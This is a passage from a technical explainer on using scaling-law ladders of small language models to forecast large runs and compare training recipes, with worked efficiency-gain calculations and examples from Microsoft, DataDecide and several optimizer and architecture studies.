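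Yandex found that the choice of held-out text affects how well the loss tracks benchmark scores. Averaging the loss also affects this, because it can hide changes on particular tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from token-level losses and the model's accuracy so far, and finds that this works better than fitting a sigmoid to the average loss.

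Other researchers fit accuracy directly to training compute, without first predicting loss. They report that this is simpler and more accurate than earlier two-step methods, and have extended it to different ratios of tokens to parameters. A direct fit still needs some models that score above chance, so it cannot replace the soft metric on a ladder where every model scores near zero.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the benchmark easier by giving small models hints of varying strength, which raises their scores above the floor. It then fits accuracy to scale and hint strength together and extrapolates to a larger model with no hint. One kind of hint mixes the next-token scores of a stronger model, the teacher, into those of the model under test. The teacher must use the same tokenizer, and it can't be the model being forecast, because its hints would leak the result into the forecast.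 Delphi uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so suitable teachers are easy to find.

The method can go wrong when hints help models of different sizes unequally. In one family of post-trained models, the smaller ones scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels, and the forecast was very poor. The researchers reduced the problem by putting the scores of the teacher and the model under test on the same scale before mixing them. On a competition mathematics exam, this correction cut the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 to 4.8 percentage points. They tried a coarse version of it on Delphi but stopped because the sweep was too expensive.

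## Comparing two training recipes by their ladders

Besides forecasting large runs, teams use ladders for the more routine job of deciding whether a new optimizer, layer design or dataset is better than their current one. A team trains the ladder again with that one change, then checks whether the losses are lower and stay lower as compute grows. It usually reports the result as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the baseline recipe would need to match the candidate's loss, divided by the compute the candidate used.

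### Turning a loss gap into compute

The team fits the one-variable law, L = E + a·C^(−γ), to the baseline ladder. If a candidate run reaches a loss L′ with compute C′, solving the law for compute gives

C_base = ((L′ − E) ÷ a)^(−1/γ)

and the efficiency gain is C_base ÷ C′. A gain of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30% more compute to do as well, and a gain below 1 means that the candidate is worse.

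The worked example from the section on fitting had a floor of 2.00, an exponent γ of 0.155 and a loss of 2.98 at the top rung. Suppose a candidate recipe reaches 2.97 with the same compute. The constant a cancels, and the gain is (0.97 ÷ 0.98)^(−1/0.155) = 1.07, so the baseline would need about 7% more compute to match the candidate's 0.01-nat improvement. Since 1/γ is about 6.5, a small percentage change in the reducible loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute about 6.5 times as large.

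Noise grows in the same way. If each run has a random error of 0.01 nats, the gap between one baseline run and one candidate run has a standard deviation of 0.014 nats, and the standard deviation of the gain is about 9%. A real gain of 5% corresponds to a gap of only 0.0074 nats, so detecting it at two standard errors would take about 15 seeds of each recipe at that size, or a similar amount of averaging over several rungs.

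The choice of baseline curve makes little difference if the team compares losses within the range of its ladder. The five curves that fitted the worked example almost equally well had floors from 1.22 to 2.32, but under all of them a gap of 0.01 nats at the top rung corresponds to between 6% and 8% of compute. Three orders of magnitude further up, the same gap corresponds to between 12% and 36%, depending on the curve. The formula gives no answer for losses below the baseline's fitted floor.

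### Microsoft's ladder

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, describes a ladder that the team used for day-to-day decisions. The number of layers determines each model's size and must be a multiple of six, because in every group of six layers, five attend only to the last 512 tokens and one attends to the whole text. The width is 256/3 times the number of layers. Every second layer has 512 experts, and each token uses eight of them. The table adds the compute of each rung at 100 tokens per active parameter, estimated as 6ND.

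| Layers | Width | Active parameters | Total parameters | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 365 million | 3.9 billion | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 18 | 1,536 | 760 million | 13 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 24 | 2,048 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 30 | 2,560 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 36 | 3,072 | 4.0 billion | 100 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| 42 | 3,584 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion | 2.2 × 10²² |
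| 66 | 5,632 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 78 | 6,656 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ |

The final model, a slightly modified version of the largest rung, has 34.7 billion active parameters. It trained on 30 trillion tokens, or 865 per active parameter, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Microsoft typically overtrains its large models, using 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Most of its architecture experiments use 100 to 200, which it describes as near compute-optimal, although this is five to ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

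The loss in Microsoft's comparisons is a weighted average over nearly 40 private test sets, with half the weight on code, 17.5% each on mathematics and on other science and engineering, 10% on general knowledge and 5% on multilingual text. The weights affect the result because the gains differ by subject. Raising the number of experts from 256 to 1,024 gave an efficiency gain of about 1.41 on general knowledge but only 1.13 on multilingual text. The weighted average gain was 1.35, compared with 1.19 for 512 experts. Microsoft still chose 512, to balance model quality against the efficiency of training and running the model.

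Compute can mean FLOPs or training time, and the two measures can favor different recipes. Microsoft normally counts FLOPs, because comparing training times would be unfair to new designs when engineers have spent years making established architectures run fast. It also measures time when the speed of its current software matters. The table compares Microsoft's layout, which alternates expert and dense layers, with two layouts that have experts in every layer. Values below 1 favor Microsoft's layout.

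| Candidate layout | Gain in FLOPs | Gain in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 384 experts per token in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| The same, with one of the eight shared by all tokens | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The shared-expert layout is 3% better in FLOPs but 18% worse in time. In the worked example, a 3% gain is a gap of 0.0045 nats, too small to distinguish from noise without many runs. The deficit in time is far larger than any plausible noise. These measurements come from the four smallest rungs, and the final run used about 1,500 times the compute of the 30-layer model trained at 100 tokens per parameter.

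Once Microsoft accepts a change, the change becomes part of the next baseline ladder. This matters because gains measured separately do not simply multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less compute a modern transformer needs than an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before transformers. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicted a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. *OmniOpt* (2026) found a milder form of the problem with two refinements to Muon. Each refinement helped on its own in every model tested, but their benefits added up only on ordinary transformers, of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and not on a model with a more efficient form of attention. At 350 million parameters, the better refinement lowered the loss by only about 0.005 nats, so small differences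 between combinations could be noise.

### Does a ranking hold at another ratio?

Comparing two changes on a ladder at 100 tokens per parameter can lead to the wrong choice for a run at 865. Suppose the first of the two laws in the section on single-ratio ladders holds (A = 300, B = 600, both exponents 0.31), one change helps as much as doubling the training data, and another helps as much as making the model 1.3 times larger. The table gives the efficiency gain of each change when baseline and candidate train at the same ratio.

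| Tokens per parameter | Change equivalent to twice the data | Change equivalent to a model 1.3 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 865 | 1.29 | 1.52 |

The data-like change wins at 100 tokens per parameter but clearly loses at 865. The team could not detect this reversal from the ladder, because with equal exponents both gains stay constant from the smallest rung to the largest.

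*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter with five optimizers. In its fits, changing the optimizer acted almost entirely like changing the amount of training data, while the model's effective size stayed between 0.95 and 1.02 times its real size. Using Muon was equivalent to training with AdamW on 2.1 times as many tokens for one architecture and dataset, and 1.4 times as many for another. For SOAP, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss, the factors were 2.6 and 1.8. If these factors hold at higher ratios of tokens to parameters, a better optimizer is equivalent to a smaller increase in compute for an overtrained model than for a ladder near the optimal ratio.

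The data factors are uncertain. When the researchers fitted a separate three-term law to each optimizer, A for AdamW was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Sharing the constants between optimizers more than halved the error in predicting the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but the researchers advise against reading the factors as universal properties. SOAP also requires more computation per step, and its factor fell from 2.6 to 1.4 when the fit used training time instead of tokens.

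A team that overtrains its production models can check its most promising comparisons by repeating them on a few small rungs at the production ratio. Each rung then takes several times the compute, so this is not practical for every idea.

### Curves that cross

A gain can also change with scale at a fixed ratio. If two recipes share a floor but have different exponents, the efficiency gain is proportional to a power of compute, so it rises or falls as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The table compares the worked example, as the baseline, with a candidate whose reducible loss is 5% lower at the smallest rung but whose exponent is 0.147 instead of 0.155.

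| Compute, relative to the smallest rung | Baseline loss | Candidate loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 3.35 | 1.24 |
| 100 (top rung) | 2.98 | 2.97 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.48 | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 2.34 | 2.35 | 0.77 |

A team that tested only the smallest size would adopt a change that wastes about a quarter of the compute of its large run. Testing all three rungs would show the gain shrinking, though the last gap, 0.014 nats, is close to the noise. Microsoft says the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows, so it plots the gain against compute and looks for changes whose benefit persists.

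The ratio of two recipes' total losses moves toward 1 as compute grows even when the efficiency gain is constant, because the floor makes up more and more of the loss. In the worked example, a constant gain of 1.4 lowers the loss by 2.5% at the smallest rung, 1.7% at the top rung and 0.7% at 1,000 times the top rung's compute. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares optimizers by this ratio. Muon had a clear lead over AdamW at small scale that shrank as compute grew, while two modifications to AdamW that make training more stable helped more at larger scale. The shrinking of Muon's lead is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the two optimizers' curves will cross. The growing benefit of the stability modifications cannot come from the floor, which makes a constant gain look smaller with scale.

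Fitting a separate floor for each recipe can also create a crossing. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared transformers with normalization layers before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They fitted curves to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm was better throughout that range. With separate floors, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and post-norm became better, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. The shared floor is easier to justify, since both designs were trained on the same text and its entropy does not depend on the model. Lourie and colleagues advise comparing recipes near the measured sizes, where the choice of floor has little effect.

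Microsoft saw the ranking of two data mixtures reverse at full scale. In an earlier generation of its models, it compared a mixture that was about half code with one that had much more science and engineering text. With 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture gave the lower loss on held-out science text, as expected. With 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens, the science-heavy mixture led early in training, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about halfway and finished ahead.

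Microsoft traced the difference to two sources with good science text but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture (about 2.4 trillion tokens in the large run) and 0.3% of the other. Microsoft hypothesizes that these sources taught the smaller model a lot and then ran out of new material. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single pair of large runs.

The team now tests mixtures on the ladder and, as Reflection AI did for Beam, shrinks the data sources for the smaller rungs. To find a mixture for the final model, it trained several thousand models of 0.76 to 4 billion active parameters. It then trained the best few candidates with about 2.8 times the compute, and the winner no longer changed with scale. This is reassuring, but the 2.8-fold step is much smaller than the one where the reversal had appeared, from 5 to 23 billion parameters, which is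 a 21-fold increase in compute at a fixed ratio.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some changes bring a modest gain on small models and a much larger one at scale. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling curves to transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, using the same irreducible loss of 1.9 nats for both. The exponent on compute was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. By the fitted exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

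When the researchers replaced four modern components of the transformer with their older versions, the exponent fell only to 0.089. They treat these components as giving a constant gain at any scale. Taken literally, though, the small difference in exponents would raise the gain by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, so the error from assuming a constant gain matters over a long extrapolation.

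Their main result depends on such an extrapolation. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and account for a factor of 3,360. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, better division of compute between model and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total could be only about 20.

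The 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times the compute of their largest transformer, so the total depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. Narrowing or widening that gap by up to 25%, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. They also fitted the best points on training curves, including points from before the learning rate had finished falling, so their exponents don't describe a ladder of finished runs. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the gain also grew within the measured range.

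The choice of baseline matters when a recipe's gain over it grows with scale. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant gain of about 2x when measured against dense transformers. A team that reports progress against an old baseline may therefore be counting the benefit of larger budgets as an improvement to its recipe.

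### Choosing between datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often comparing small training runs identifies the better of two datasets. The team trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The collections included well-known public ones and versions with different filtering, deduplication and mixing. Every size trained at 100 tokens per parameter, but for models below 1 billion parameters, the runs with extra seeds stopped after 25% of the compute of the largest run. The project took about 820,000 GPU hours.

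The better collection in each pair was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the collections by the scores of small models of one size, such as 150 million parameters, ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. A run at that size takes about 2% of the compute of the largest run. Guessing would get half the pairs right, and with 300 pairs, 80% leaves about 60 wrong choices. Many of those are probably near-ties, where a wrong choice matters little, but a team choosing between its two best candidates usually faces a near-tie.

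Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several model sizes and ranking the collections by the extrapolated scores. None was more accurate than ranking at a single size with the same compute. Only a fitted curve can predict a crossing, but rankings at one size were already mostly right, so there were probably few real crossings to predict. Extrapolation also magnifies noise, so the difference between two extrapolated scores is noisier than the difference between two measured ones.

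The fitted curves often crossed, but the researchers could not tell how many of the crossings were real. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores for some collections varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

Choosing a better measure helped more than fitting curves. Replacing accuracy with the probability the model gives the correct answer raised the share of correct choices on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. With this change, comparing small models that used 0.01% of the target's compute identified the better collection more than 80% of the time on some tasks. However, the largest model in the study has only 1 billion parameters, and Microsoft's reversal appeared between 5 and 23 billion. The study also used a single ratio of 100 tokens per parameter, so it did not test whether the rankings hold for more heavily overtrained models.

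### Retuning each candidate

A comparison is fair only if each recipe has settings that suit it. A team usually tunes its baseline over many months, then tries a new idea with the baseline's learning rate and batch size. In the worked example, if those settings raise the candidate's loss by 0.02 nats, they hide a gain of about 14%. Researchers create the opposite bias when they tune their own method carefully and copy the baseline's settings from an old paper.

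Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose a protocol with three levels of retuning. All three compare a new architecture with its baseline at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs:

- Reuse the baseline's best model size, training length, learning rate and batch size, which takes five runs.
- Search four to six model sizes at each budget but keep the baseline's learning rate and batch size, which takes 20 to 30 runs.
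- Also search a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for every model, which takes 320 to 480 runs with a 4 × 4 grid.

They recommend the levels that need less compute when the new design is close to the baseline. Their two published baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, suggest this can work even for fairly different designs. Qwen3.5 replaces most of its attention layers with a recurrent alternative, while OLMo 3 limits most of its attention to a sliding window. For a model of about a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the fitted formulas give best learning rates within about 7% of each other and best batch sizes within about 20%. But both used the same optimizer, and a new one would probably need its own search.

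Small models need the most tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding such a setting is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. With 4 or 16 settings per size, no scaling law was visible at 4 to 34 million parameters, and the fitted law became accurate only with 256. A candidate recipe that looks worse on the smallest rungs may just be harder to tune there. Being harder to tune is still a practical disadvantage, and Lourie and colleagues counted it against post-norm, which needed several times as many trials as pre-norm.

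Tuning can also change what researchers believe about a method. Gundlach and colleagues note that plain stochastic gradient descent long seemed unsuitable for transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap with Adam. They tuned the learning rate separately for LSTMs and transformers, but acknowledge that a more thorough search might have improved the LSTM's exponent and so changed their largest estimated gain.

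Both recipes also have to finish their learning-rate schedules before they are compared. Wang and colleagues found that rankings can reverse while the rate is falling, so they compare only final checkpoints. They then train models of about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens to check whether the gain persists through longer training. They also search again for the learning rate and batch size, because the best settings they measured differed from those their fitted formulas predicted.
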